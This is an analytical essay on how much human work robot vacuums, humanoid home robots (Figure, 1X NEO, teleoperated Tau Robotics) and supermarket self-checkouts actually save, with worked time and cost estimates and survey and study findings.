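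The Roborock Saros Z70, which went on sale in 2025, has a folding arm that comes out of its top and lifts objects of up to 300 grams, such as socks and light slippers. The robot can clean around an object, then come back to move it and clean underneath. The owner has less to pick up but has to set where things should go, and somebody still has to take the socks to the laundry. A school bag or a dining chair is far too heavy for the arm. General-purpose home robots, with larger arms and hands, are meant to do more of this tidying.

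None of these features has ended routine upkeep. Fadilpasic (2026), in *How Long Do Owners Say Robot Vacuums Typically Last?*, advises owners to clean the brushes, filters, wheels and sensors, even on models with self-cleaning features. One owner whose Roomba had lasted nine years had replaced its brushes and battery, and recommended cleaning the brushes every month. Fadilpasic reports a consensus among users that a robot lasts three to five years, though one failed within ten months and another lasted about a decade with four new batteries and a new bumper sensor.

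Some owners of recent robot vacuums still have to rescue them, as the first Roomba owners described. Kasiya reports recent complaints about Roombas that get stuck on carpets, in corners and under furniture. Forum posts and customer reviews can't show how common such failures are, because people whose robots fail have more reason to write.

### A month with a self-emptying dock

The formula for human minutes per use, *L* + *pE* + *cK* + *M*/*n*, shows how much difference a dock makes. A hypothetical household runs its robot 20 times a month. Somebody spends 3 minutes clearing the floor before each run and 2 minutes emptying the bin afterwards. The robot gets stuck on one run in ten, and freeing it takes 5 minutes. Cleaning the brushes, filters and sensors takes 20 minutes a month. Nobody watches the robot or inspects the floor afterwards.

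Without a dock, each run takes (3 + 2) + 0.1 × 5 + 0 + 20/20 = 6.5 minutes of human time, or 130 minutes a month.

With a dock, the household spends 3 minutes a month changing a bag instead of 40 minutes emptying the vacuum. This moves dust removal from *L*, where it counted on every run, to *M*, where it counts once a month. Each run now takes 3 + 0.5 + 0 + 23/20 = 4.65 minutes of the household's time, or 93 minutes a month.

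The advantage grows if the robot runs more often. At 40 runs a month, emptying the bin by hand would take 80 minutes. The bag would not fill twice as fast, because the extra runs mostly collect dust that the robot would otherwise pick up on a later run.

The table compares this household with three others. The first cleans its robot for 15 minutes after every run, as the forum enthusiasts often did, and does no other upkeep. The second has a dock and a camera that halves the time spent clearing the floor. The third has no robot and vacuums by hand once a week for 25 minutes, the midpoint of the 20 to 30 minutes that Fink and colleagues give as the usual length of a session.

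| How the household cleans | Human minutes per clean | Cleans per month | Human minutes per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early robot, cleaned after every run | 18.5 | 20 | 370 |
| Robot with a bin emptied by hand | 6.5 | 20 | 130 |
| Robot with a self-emptying dock | 4.65 | 20 | 93 |
| Robot with a dock and half the floor clearing | 3.15 | 20 | 63 |
| Ordinary vacuum cleaner, once a week | 25 | 4.3 | 108 |

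On these assumptions, the dock makes the robot slightly less work than weekly vacuuming. Two 15-minute sessions a month on the stairs and corners would bring its total to 123 minutes, which is more than weekly vacuuming takes. With the dock, clearing the floor takes 60 of the 93 minutes, so a better camera or a tidier household would save more time than improving the dust bag further.

### Cleaner floors or less work

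The household with the dock gets nearly five times as many cleans as the one that vacuums by hand, for roughly the same amount of work. If it ran the robot only twice a week, its work would fall to about 53 minutes a month. So whether a robot saves time depends partly on how often its owner runs it, much as the time a washing machine saves depends on how often the family changes its sheets.

Frequent cleaning can make up for weak cleaning. Suppose dust settles at a steady rate, and a clean every *T* days removes a share *e* of the dust on the floor. In the long run, each clean must remove *T* days' worth of dust, so the floor has *T*/*e* days' worth just before a clean and *T*/*e* − *T*/2 on average.

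A hard floor holds an average of 3.6 days' worth of dust if a person vacuums it weekly and removes 98% each time, but only 0.6 days' worth if a robot vacuums it daily and removes 90%. On carpet, a daily robot that removes only 35% leaves an average of 2.4 days' worth, which is still less than a person would leave by vacuuming weekly and removing everything. The robot loses that advantage if it removes less than 25%. This calculation favors the robot, because dirt it misses on carpet can sink deeper and become harder to remove, and because it covers only the parts of the floor the robot reaches.

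Owners' reports mostly fit this picture. In the survey, the share who cleaned at least every other day rose from 22% before they had a Roomba to 32% with one. The forum enthusiasts noticed less dust and pet hair, but said that cleaning took longer than with an ordinary vacuum, though it was split into smaller pieces. Sung and colleagues concluded that the robot had not saved them time or labour. Six of the nine Swiss households did not feel that their home was cleaner or that they had saved time.

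The Swiss diaries offer some evidence that the robot replaced work. Vacuuming by hand fell from 17% of all recorded cleaning tasks before the robot arrived to 8% six months later. But a share of tasks doesn't show how long people spent vacuuming, and Fink and colleagues suspect that taking part in the study had prompted extra vacuuming at the start. They also found no relation between the time a household spent on cleaning and how much dust they saw in the home, so one may not be a reliable measure of the other.

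Any time one person saves may also come partly from someone else doing the work. Of the 89 men in the survey who lived with other people and were the robot's main user, only 27 had previously been responsible for the vacuuming. The change was smaller in the Swiss homes, where men did 14% of the vacuuming by hand and 23% of the robot's runs. Women remained the main users of both the ordinary vacuum and the robot.

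A household may value the robot even if it saves no time overall. Before they had a Roomba, owners in the survey mostly vacuumed at weekends and on other days when they were at home. The Roomba could clean while they were at work or putting the children to bed. Three minutes of picking up before leaving the house may be easier to fit in than half an hour of vacuuming on a Sunday.

None of these studies weighed the dust on people's floors, and none followed a matched group without robots for long enough to compare total working time. Forlizzi came closest to a controlled comparison in a study, summarised in Experientia's *Ethnographic study of robotic products in the home*, that gave six families either a robot or a stick vacuum. The families with a robot cleaned more often, and more of their members took part, while the stick vacuum changed little. This suggests that the robot changed how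 people cleaned in ways that another new appliance did not. But six families are too few to show how much time the robot saved, and a family that cleans more often may be doing more work, living with less dust, or both.

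## Home robots: can a machine take over the loading?

The arm on the Roborock Saros Z70 can lift a sock but not a dining chair. A robot with legs, two arms and proper hands could in principle load and unload a dishwasher, which is most of the work that dishwasher owners still do. If a robot could do both reliably, that would show that people had been loading dishwashers only because nobody had built a machine to do it. Several companies have tried such robots in real homes.

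### Why dishes are harder to handle than to wash

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve the ability to see and grasp, so people do both without noticing the effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult.

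A dishwasher's water jets can clean plates without locating them, but a robot that picks a wet glass out of a full sink has to find the edge of a transparent object and grip it firmly enough to hold it without cracking it.

Moravec's paradox now applies more to handling objects than to moving around, so getting to the sink is easier for a robot than loading the dishes. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment of robots for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. They found that robots already deliver food and inspect underwater equipment commercially, while most work that involves handling objects remains in the laboratory.

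Variety makes the handling harder still. Rivière and Denain report that a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, but the napkins were alike and the robot stayed in one place. In warehouses, robots pick up thousands of kinds of object with over 99% reliability, but the warehouse can be built around them. A home changes all the time, and its owner won't want to retrain a robot to handle a new saucepan. *π0.5* (2025), an announcement by Physical Intelligence, which makes AI models for robots, calls coping with such changes the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity.

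The mechanical hand may no longer be the main obstacle. NEO, a home robot from the American-Norwegian company 1X, has hands that can move in 25 independent ways, compared with 27 for a human hand. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) reports that sensors in the fingers detect when a grape is about to slip, so the robot can support it from below instead of squeezing harder. But engineers had programmed some of the movements in 1X's demonstration video in advance or controlled them remotely. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) likewise concludes that NEO's hands still need reliable software before they can handle everyday chores.

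Part of the difficulty is a shortage of training examples. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) points out that AI models learned language from a huge stock of existing text, but no such stock records how hard to press on a mop or how to hold a cup. Progress has been fast where companies have collected examples. The designer of the Robot Olympics, a set of everyday tasks meant to stretch current robots, expected that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both using cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he "wildly underestimated" what was possible. Even so, the robots' success rate on these tasks averaged only about 52%, according to Rivière and Denain.

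### Four minutes in one kitchen

In January 2026 the Californian company Figure showed a humanoid robot unloading a dishwasher, walking across a full-sized kitchen to stack the dishes in cabinets, then reloading the machine and starting the wash. The task took four minutes and 61 actions, with no human intervention, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. When its hands were full, the robot closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot.

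Helix 02, the AI model that controlled the robot, has three layers. The slowest interprets the scene and an instruction such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it". The middle layer uses images from the head and palm cameras and touch readings from the fingertips to set a target for every joint 200 times a second. The fastest keeps the robot balanced and adjusts its joints 1,000 times a second. Figure trained the fastest layer in simulation to copy more than 1,000 hours of human movement, and that layer replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

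The video shows that a machine can load a dishwasher, but it covers only one successful run, and Figure's announcement gives no success rate. The 61 actions included both unloading and reloading, so the robot probably handled far fewer dishes than there were in the Michigan study's eight place settings. Rivière and Denain note that the robot handled plates, bowls and glasses but not forks or knives, and was about 40% slower than a person.

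Figure also trained Helix 02 on data from the places where the robot would work (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*). A company could hardly do that for every customer's kitchen.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure's next test dealt with this problem but did not involve dishes. In September 2026, the company's chief executive announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there without any new training (Adcock, 2026). The robots used a new model, Helix 2.5, to tidy toys in a living room, fold towels and make a bed.

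Figure published the results in *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. "Zero-shot" here means that the homes and the objects were new to the robot. The chores were not: Figure had trained a separate version of the model for each one, using examples from other places. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean account of the results, gives the counts:

| Chore | What counted as a success | With pretraining on human behaviour | Without it |
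|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, duvet spread out | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the last figure as 9%, although its own counts come to 8.3%.

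The scoring was strict. A robot that folded a towel but failed to put it in the basket got no credit for that towel, and the whole trial failed if even one towel was missing or a person intervened for safety. The robot had one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. Staff scattered the toys and crumpled the bedding before each trial instead of arranging them in a set pattern.

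Because of this rule, 56% understates how much of the work got done. If the robot had the same independent chance of success with each of 14 toys, a 40% success rate for the whole set would imply about 94% per toy (0.94 multiplied by itself 14 times is about 0.4), and the robot would leave an average of about one toy on the floor per trial. Some failures must have been worse, since a safety intervention ended the trial and left the remaining toys where they were.

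By the same arithmetic, a robot loading dishes would do worse. If it had a 94% chance of loading each of 40 pieces successfully, it would finish a load about 8% of the time. To finish nine loads in ten, it would need to succeed with 99.7% of pieces. A glass broken over the cutlery is also a bigger problem than a toy left on the floor.

"Pretraining" is the general training a model receives before anyone teaches it a particular chore. Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 on Index, a collection of recordings of people doing ordinary activities. The comparison model had the same design and examples of the three chores but no pretraining, so the difference between 8% and 56% is good evidence that pretraining on recordings of people helps. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of the recordings.

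Figure also compared Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes with a version of Helix 02 that did the same work in the place where it had trained. Helix 2.5 succeeded about as often, with half as many task examples. This suggests that being in an unfamiliar home was no longer the main reason for failure.

It is less clear whether more recordings will keep helping. Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount, and each doubling improved their predictions of the robot's next movement by a regular amount. But better predictions don't necessarily mean that the robot will make proportionally more beds.

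Figure ran the test itself, although 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reported that the evaluation was blind. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reported that others in the industry said the model did not generalise at all. That seems too strong if it refers to new homes and objects, since the test used homes and objects the robot had not trained with. It would be fair as a warning about new chores, which Figure did not test.

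### The rest of the kitchen

Rivière and Denain's assessment, published in February 2026, seven months before Helix 2.5, covered six household chores. One was cleaning a kitchen after a meal, which included loading and starting the dishwasher, cleaning other items and putting them away, and wiping the cooking surfaces. Various robots had done parts of this, but none had done all of it, so Rivière and Denain rated it "significant limits in lab". Laundry folding and bedroom tidying earned a higher rating, "validated in lab", because Physical Intelligence had shown both in homes where its robots had not trained.

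In February, Figure had not shown that its robots could tidy up in a new place, but in September it did so with hundreds of trials of Helix 2.5. Newer models from other laboratories can also follow instructions for multi-step jobs with various kitchen appliances in unfamiliar places. But the Helix 2.5 trials included no dishes, so they don't show that a robot can reliably load a stranger's dishwasher.

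Rivière and Denain suspect that robots will have more trouble with objects in unfamiliar states than with unfamiliar kitchens. For example, the food may be dried instead of fresh, or the dishwasher almost full instead of almost empty. Loading the last bowl may require moving three others to make room. Nobody had tested these variations at the time of their assessment.

Rivière and Denain found household robots to be two to ten times slower than people, but slowness matters less, because a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves the owner's time if the owner can do something else. In one of Figure's videos, Helix 2.5 took over five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). If nobody has to watch, that is no worse than a dishwasher's two-hour cycle.

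### Ten chores a day

Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000. A household that gives its robot ten chores a day would notice the difference between that and 56%. If each chore succeeds or fails independently, the days look like this:

| Success rate per chore | Chores left unfinished per day | Days with all ten finished |
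|---|---|---|
| 56% | 4.4 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

If the robot succeeds at each chore 56% of the time, the owner would come home to a finished list of ten chores about once a year. The robot could still save a good deal of work. Suppose each chore takes 8 minutes by hand, or 80 minutes in all, and the owner spends half a minute checking each result. If the owner has to redo every failed chore, checking takes 5 minutes and redoing an average of 4.4 chores takes about 35, for a total of about 40 minutes. If a failure usually means one stray toy or towel and takes a minute to fix, the total falls to about 9 minutes.

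Retrying failed chores would also raise the success rate, from 56% to 81% if the two attempts were independent, without delaying an owner who is out. In one of Figure's videos, the robot missed an object, changed its angle and tried again. But a sofa that stops the robot once may well stop it again, and the robot can retry a chore only if it can tell that the first attempt failed. If it can't, the owner has to check all ten chores to find the four or so that went wrong.

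These sums assume that the ten chores are about as hard as the three that Figure tested. They also leave out the robot's upkeep. Figure's robot charges wirelessly, so the owner doesn't have to plug it in, but someone presumably has to wash its fabric covers.

### The cleaner in another building

A company can put a robot in people's homes before its AI is good enough to run the robot alone if a person elsewhere controls the robot through cameras and a network. This is called teleoperation. Tau Robotics, a start-up in San Francisco, sells house cleaning this way. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *You can hire these humanoid robots to clean your home* (2026), its robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash. A person controls them from a central location with some help from AI.

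Tau launched the service in July 2026 at $30 an hour, as a pilot open to 1,000 households. By November it had completed a couple of hundred cleanings and charged $60 for a weekly cleaning with two robots, or $100 for a single visit, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. For jobs such as making beds and folding laundry, the operator performs the movements while sensors transmit them for the robot to copy.

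The magazine's reporter booked a cleaning without at first identifying as a journalist. The robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau's co-founder, Cornelia Weinzierl, blamed heat, which had shut down the operator's equipment. Because the robot was operated remotely, a fault in another building could stop it, a problem an ordinary cleaner does not have. A second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

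Tau moves cleaning work from the customer, or from a local cleaner, to an operator, without necessarily reducing the amount people do. If an operator controls a robot throughout a one-hour visit, the visit uses an hour of paid human time. The robots are thorough but slow, so a cleaner in the flat could probably finish the same work sooner. Shops without checkouts have also used remote workers to review purchases that their camera systems could not resolve.

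An operator spends less time on each robot only as the robot does more by itself. If a robot needs a person for a share *f* of the time, one operator can serve at most 1/*f* robots. At *f* = 1, each robot needs its own operator. At *f* = 0.1, one person could in theory run ten robots, but in practice fewer, because two robots will sometimes need help at once. Weinzierl says Tau's robots can already vacuum and mop without human help, though a robot vacuum can do those chores for far less money.

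### Cleaning homes to collect data

Tau's low prices make more sense as a discount given in exchange for data. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that each robot costs $50,000 to make. At $30 an hour, a robot would need about 1,670 hours of paid cleaning to cover that, even if its operators were unpaid. Tau tells customers that the cleaning is cheap because their homes are used for training. While cleaning a kitchen, the operator also produces examples for a model that may later do the job alone. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) reported that people were joining a waiting list.

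Figure's robots had no remote operators in the 30 homes, but they depend on videos of people doing everyday activities. People around the world record these videos and upload them through an app, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*. By October more than 90,000 people were contributing each week, adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second, according to Fox. That is an average of about four hours a week from each contributor. Unlike Tau's operators, these people don't have to be available each time a robot makes a bed, and any number of robots can use what they record.

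### Tidying up before the robot comes

Tau's customers also have some work to do before the robots arrive. MarketWatch's reporter, Christine Ji, put away the mail and taped paper over photographs of herself, because the robots stream video to their operators and Tau stores the unblurred footage indefinitely unless the customer asks the company to delete it. Ji also kept the robots out of the bedroom and bathroom, as Tau allows all its customers to do, so she still had to do any cleaning there herself.

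Robot vacuum owners clear the floor so the machine won't get stuck. Ji's preparations had nothing to do with the robots' abilities, so more skilful robots would not have made them unnecessary. Robots that worked without an operator and kept no footage might have done so. Some people also tidy up before a human cleaner comes.

### A robot of one's own

1X sells NEO to households for $20,000 or rents it for $499 a month, with a $200 deposit. In July 2026, 1X planned to have robots in American homes by the end of the year, with remote operators controlling them at first (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). NEO was on sale in late October, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset still controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). As of early December, the delivery deadline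 is a few weeks away.

1X has much the same motive as Tau. As 钟 describes, its AI does some tasks and remote workers do the rest so that the company can get robots into homes early, collect data there and gradually give the AI more of the work. A buyer who wants a self-sufficient machine is therefore paying partly for abilities the robot doesn't have yet.

The price also explains why companies want one robot to do many chores. If NEO only loaded and unloaded the dishwasher, it would save the household that does not rinse about 49 hours a year (215 loads at 13.8 minutes each). Renting it costs $5,988 a year, or about $120 for each hour saved. Porras and colleagues valued the owner's time at $23.40 an hour. At that rate, NEO would have to save nearly five hours of housework a week to be worth renting. A household that bought one and kept it for five years would need to save a little over three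 hours a week, not counting the cost of any repairs.

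## Self-checkout: the shopper scans and the attendant watches

Unlike Tau's robots, which move cleaning from the customer to a paid operator, self-checkout has customers do the scanning that cashiers were paid to do. American retailers first tried the machines in the 1990s, and the share of supermarkets that had them rose from 6% in 1999 to 38% in 2003, according to *Pseudo-Automation*, a study of cashiers by Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025). Broderick (2026) reports in *Self-checkout may be faster for shoppers, but it comes at a cost* that customers now use self-checkout for more than half of transactions in shops that offer it.

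Shoppers took over part of the grocer's work before self-checkout. In the nineteenth century, a customer usually gave a list to a clerk, who measured out and wrapped the goods. The first Piggly Wiggly, which opened in 1916, let customers take packaged goods off the shelves. Few people today would call taking goods off a shelf unpaid labour, and some of the irritation with self-checkout may fade too.

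### Who does each step

A cashier does several jobs in the minute or two that a customer stands at the till. Self-checkout divides them between the shopper, the machine and an attendant:

| Step | Staffed checkout | Self-checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Find the barcode and scan it | Cashier | Shopper |
| Identify and weigh loose goods | Cashier enters a code, till weighs | Shopper picks from a menu, machine weighs |
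| Add up the bill | Till | Machine |
| Bag the goods | Cashier or shopper | Shopper |
| Take payment | Cashier, with a card terminal | Machine |
| Remove security tags | Cashier | Attendant |
| Check the age of someone buying alcohol | Cashier | Attendant |
| Catch unscanned goods | Cashier, while scanning | Attendant, with scales and cameras |

The main step that self-checkout newly automates is taking payment. Tills could already add up a bill, and barcode scanners have looked up prices since the 1970s, so much of a cashier's work was turning each item until its barcode faced the scanner. The shopper now does this work, which is similar to loading plates into a dishwasher. Moradi and colleagues call the arrangement "pseudo-automation" because the shop shifts the task to its customers instead of automating it.

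Shoppers are worse at scanning than cashiers. A cashier remembers where the barcode is on a bag of rice and knows the code for loose bananas, while a shopper has to look for both. Cashiers also learn to catch items a customer has overlooked, and one manager described two reminders for this, BOB ("bottom of the basket") and LISA ("look inside for all items"). A Californian cashier told Moradi and colleagues that he felt he had to scan correctly because he was paid to, and that customers didn't feel this obligation.

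Employees still check ages because the law restricts who may buy alcohol, and they still remove security tags because a shopper who could take them off could also steal the goods. Both reasons are unrelated to skill.

### One attendant, six machines

The attendant is usually a cashier who deals with exceptions and watches for unscanned goods. For *AI in Context*, a 2019 report from the research institute Data & Society, Alexandra Mateescu and Madeleine Clare Elish interviewed supermarket workers and managers in the Los Angeles area. One attendant, Lisa, hated working on the side of the shop that had six machines instead of four. Customers who got stuck often froze instead of asking for help, so she had to read their body language. Often she only had to point to the "Credit" button on the screen.

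A sales manager wanted the most experienced cashiers at the self-checkout machines, because an attendant who isn't watching closely lets shoppers leave with goods they haven't paid for. A cashier named Luis often unjammed the cash dispensers, though this wasn't in his job description. Mateescu and Elish concluded that self-service had "reconfigured" cashiers' skills and responsibilities without reducing them.

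The criminologist Adrian Beck surveyed 6,170 attendants at nine large chains for *Working on the 'Front Line' of Retail Self-checkout* (2022), published by ECR Retail Loss, a research group that works with retailers. Most usually worked alone, and 38% of those who did watched seven or more machines. Many dealt with the same exceptions "many times an hour": 62% said this of age checks, 59% of security tags and 56% of weight alerts, which go off when the scale under the bags registers something that hasn't been scanned. Nearly two thirds said they could not cope with their machines, or could cope only when the shop was quiet.

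The survey relies on attendants' own estimates, and one retailer supplied half of the responses. Everseen, which sells cameras for self-checkouts, helped pay for the survey. Everseen's *Retail Shrink Statistics* (2026) quotes a newer ECR Retail Loss report, according to which every 10,000 extra self-checkout transactions bring 1,000 more calls for staff.

About a third of attendants in Beck's survey worked stints of more than three hours. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on keeping watch applies to displays where very little happens, so it doesn't cover a busy self-checkout. But each alert takes the attendant's eyes off the other machines. A grocery cashier told Moradi and colleagues that some thieves exploit this, with one person setting off an alert on purpose so that an accomplice at another machine can steal.

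### Cashiers who police their customers

For *Pseudo-Automation*, Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former cashiers from 15 American states. They recruited the first ten through a workers' rights organisation and an online forum called "retailhell". Because those cashiers might have been unusually hostile to the machines, the researchers recruited the other 12 through a Facebook advertisement. They noticed no meaningful difference between the two groups.

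At an ordinary till, a cashier serves one person at a time and follows a routine, while a self-checkout attendant looks after several people at once and usually approaches one of them because something has gone wrong. One attendant went to remove organic lemons that a customer had rung up by mistake, saw two unscanned items in the bag and asked about them. The customer swore at her. Shops generally told cashiers to report suspected thieves without confronting them, partly because a thief might be armed, but still relied on cashiers to notice thefts.

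The cashiers had found ways to prevent theft without accusing anybody. One, which Moradi and colleagues call "scapegoating", is to blame the machine. One manager runs after customers who have left without paying and tells them their card didn't go through. Another tactic, "hyperservicing", is to offer a suspected thief so much help that the person gives up. A worker at a home-improvement store said this had recovered quite a few carts of expensive goods that people had abandoned near the exit. Moradi and colleagues call both tactics "relational patchwork", the work of repairing relations between people when technology has put them at odds.

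Scapegoating the machine works because everybody knows it makes mistakes. Moradi and colleagues point out that attendants would lose this excuse if the machines became accurate enough for people to trust. An alert would then be much closer to an accusation, so a more accurate machine could make the attendant's job harder.

Some of the cashiers preferred self-checkout duty, which had quiet spells, to the staffed tills. The tills had become more tiring because customers with a few items now used the machines, leaving the cashiers with the large purchases. Only two of the 22 people interviewed were no longer working as cashiers, so the interviews missed most people whom the machines might have displaced.

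In a larger survey that Moradi and colleagues cite, workers in shops with self-checkout reported more rudeness from customers. Short staffing may be part of the reason. The Shift Project's *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* examines whether employers have cut more staff than the machines can replace, using data from more than 14,000 workers at 135 large American service companies.

### Goods that leave without a scan

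Retailers call missing stock "shrink", whether the cause is theft, damage or a clerical error. *Self-Scan Checkouts and Retail Loss* (Beck, 2011) found that self-checkout had little effect on shrink. With much more data, Beck reached the opposite conclusion in ECR Retail Loss' *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018). He compared shops with and without the machines and used video analysis of €72 billion of self-checkout transactions. Unscanned goods came to 0.44% of self-checkout sales and 9.5% of the shops' recorded shrink.

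From these and other data, Beck estimated that each 1% of sales that goes through self-checkout adds at least one basis point, or 0.01% of sales, to a shop's shrink. A shop that took half its sales this way would lose an extra 0.5% of sales. In 2018 Beck described this as a 75% increase in losses, and in 2022 as a 30% increase. The first figure implies that a grocer would otherwise lose about 0.7% of sales, while the second is based on a loss of 1.5%.

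Matt Hopkins of the University of Leicester led the largest study so far, which ECR Retail Loss commissioned and released in June 2026. It covers 39 retailers with a combined turnover of €1 trillion. Shrink rose by an average of 22% in the first year after a shop installed self-checkout, a figure that Everseen says comes from eight grocers and 1,300 shops. The Grocer reports that shops with the machines also had 33% more shrink than shops without them. The 22% is the better guide to the machines' effect, because retailers may have installed them first in busy city shops where people steal more anyway.

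Press accounts of the study seem to disagree about the trend. The Grocer reports that self-checkout losses have grown since 2018 as a share of total sales, while Convenience Store reports that total losses are no higher than in 2018. Both could be true if shoppers now use self-checkout for more of their purchases and other kinds of loss have fallen. Everseen quotes a 2024 estimate that losses come to about 0.46% of self-checkout sales. CSP Daily News' *Theft With Self-Checkout Amounts to 3.5% of Sales* gives a far higher figure, but it comes from Grabango, which sold a rival checkout technology.

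The most common error is a missed scan, which happens in 1% to 4.8% of transactions and costs the shop €2.50 on average. Shoppers pick the wrong product from the menu in about 0.2% of transactions, which costs €1.50 each time. A "walkaway", when a shopper leaves without paying for anything, costs €88, about the same as 35 missed scans.

The figures for walkaways are inconsistent. Everseen quotes a rate of 90 for every 10,000 extra transactions. At €88 each, walkaways would cost about €0.79 per transaction, or 4% of a €20 basket, which is more than eight times the estimate for all self-checkout losses. Perhaps staff catch many of these people at the door. ECR Retail Loss' *Tackling the Self-Checkout "Walkaway" Problem* reports lower figures from 18 retailers, typically 0.3% to 0.7% of self-checkout sales, but several of them had no reliable data.

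It is also unclear how much of the loss is theft. Retailers' estimates of the deliberate share range from 6% to 80%. Attendants in Beck's survey put it at 51% on average, while respondents to ECR Retail Loss' *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (2022), mostly loss-prevention staff, put it at 43%. In a LendingTree survey described in Fortune (2024), 15% of American shoppers admitted to stealing at a self-checkout. Almost 40% of British shoppers told The Grocer that they had failed to scan at least one item, but that figure includes honest mistakes.

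Most missed scans are hidden failures, and a quick check finds few of them. Some shops let customers scan goods with a handheld device as they walk around, and staff then recheck a few baskets. When staff rechecked only some of the items, they found an error in 2.88% of baskets, according to Beck's 2018 study. When staff at one retailer rescanned everything in 20,000 randomly chosen baskets, they found an error in 43.4%. The two checks covered different customers, which may explain part of the gap. But an attendant who picks five items at random from a basket of 30 has a one-in-six chance of finding the single item the customer missed.

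### Cameras over the scanner

Some self-checkouts use a camera to catch missed scans. Software tracks each item as the shopper moves it and compares the video with the list of scanned goods. If an item reaches the bag without being scanned, the screen prompts the shopper to check. This reveals a mistake that would otherwise stay hidden, and the shopper usually fixes it without help. In the University of Leicester study, shoppers corrected themselves in more than 80% of cases after such a prompt.

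Total losses fell much less, by 9%. The cameras may fail to detect many missed scans, and someone who means to steal can ignore a prompt. Most of these systems also aren't built to catch walkaways. Convenience Store reports that some retailers expect thieves to adapt by stacking products to hide one from the camera, or by deliberately making their payments fail. Everseen, a vendor, claims that its cameras reduce staff interventions by 30%, which would matter to an attendant with eight machines.

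Simpler devices did as well or better. Screens that show shoppers their own image reduced losses by 12%, and one retailer's exit gates reduced walkaways by 28%. The Grocer reports that the gates also cut the store's losses by 30 to 40 basis points over a year. That is more than the average increase in losses that Everseen reports after a shop installs self-checkout, which is 26 basis points, though the gates may also have stopped shoplifters who never went near a checkout.

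### What the shop saves

A Canadian grocery chain that replaces cashiers with machines saves on wages and, according to Toronto Metropolitan University (2026), also avoids pension and employment insurance contributions. It has to weigh these savings against the price of the machines, the attendant's pay and the extra losses. Beck's 2018 study did not include labour savings. According to Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026), the Leicester study recommends better analysis of how savings compare with losses.

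A hypothetical shop has 60 customers an hour, each with a $20 basket. A cashier takes two minutes per customer, so the shop needs two cashiers working without a break. It could instead install six machines and pay one attendant. Moradi and colleagues give the median wage of American cashiers in May 2022 as $13.58 an hour. At that wage, labour costs about 45 cents per customer with two cashiers and half that with one attendant, a saving of about 23 cents.

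If the six machines cost $30,000 each, including upkeep, and last seven years in a shop that is open 12 hours a day, they add 10 cents per customer. Losses at 0.46% of sales add another 9 cents. After these costs, the shop saves about 4 cents per customer, or a little under $10,000 a year. The times and the machine price are assumptions. The calculation also leaves out the cost of ordinary tills and the items that cashiers miss, and counting either would favour the machines.

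If losses exceeded 0.64% of sales, this shop would do better with cashiers. A second attendant would eliminate the wage saving. That helps explain the closures in Long Beach, California, where 10 of 13 shops told the city they had closed self-checkout lanes after it required one employee for every three machines, as Donegan (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Coffee*.

### What the shopper's time is worth

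Suppose a shopper takes 3 minutes to scan, bag and pay for the same basket. That time counts as loading in the formula for human minutes per use. The attendant covers 60 customers an hour, which adds 1 minute per customer for exceptions and checking. The total is 4 minutes of human work, twice the 2 minutes with a cashier, but the shop pays for only 1 minute instead of 2.

The shop's sum values the shopper's time at zero. If a shopper's time is worth the same $13.58 an hour as a cashier's, the result depends on which minutes count:

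| How to count the shopper's time | Cost or gain to the shopper | Shop and shopper together |
|---|---|---|
| At zero | 0 | Gain of 4 cents |
| All three minutes of scanning, bagging and paying | Cost of 68 cents | Loss of 64 cents |
| Only the extra minute compared with a staffed till | Cost of 23 cents | Loss of 19 cents |
| The extra minute, less two minutes of queuing saved | Gain of 23 cents | Gain of 26 cents |

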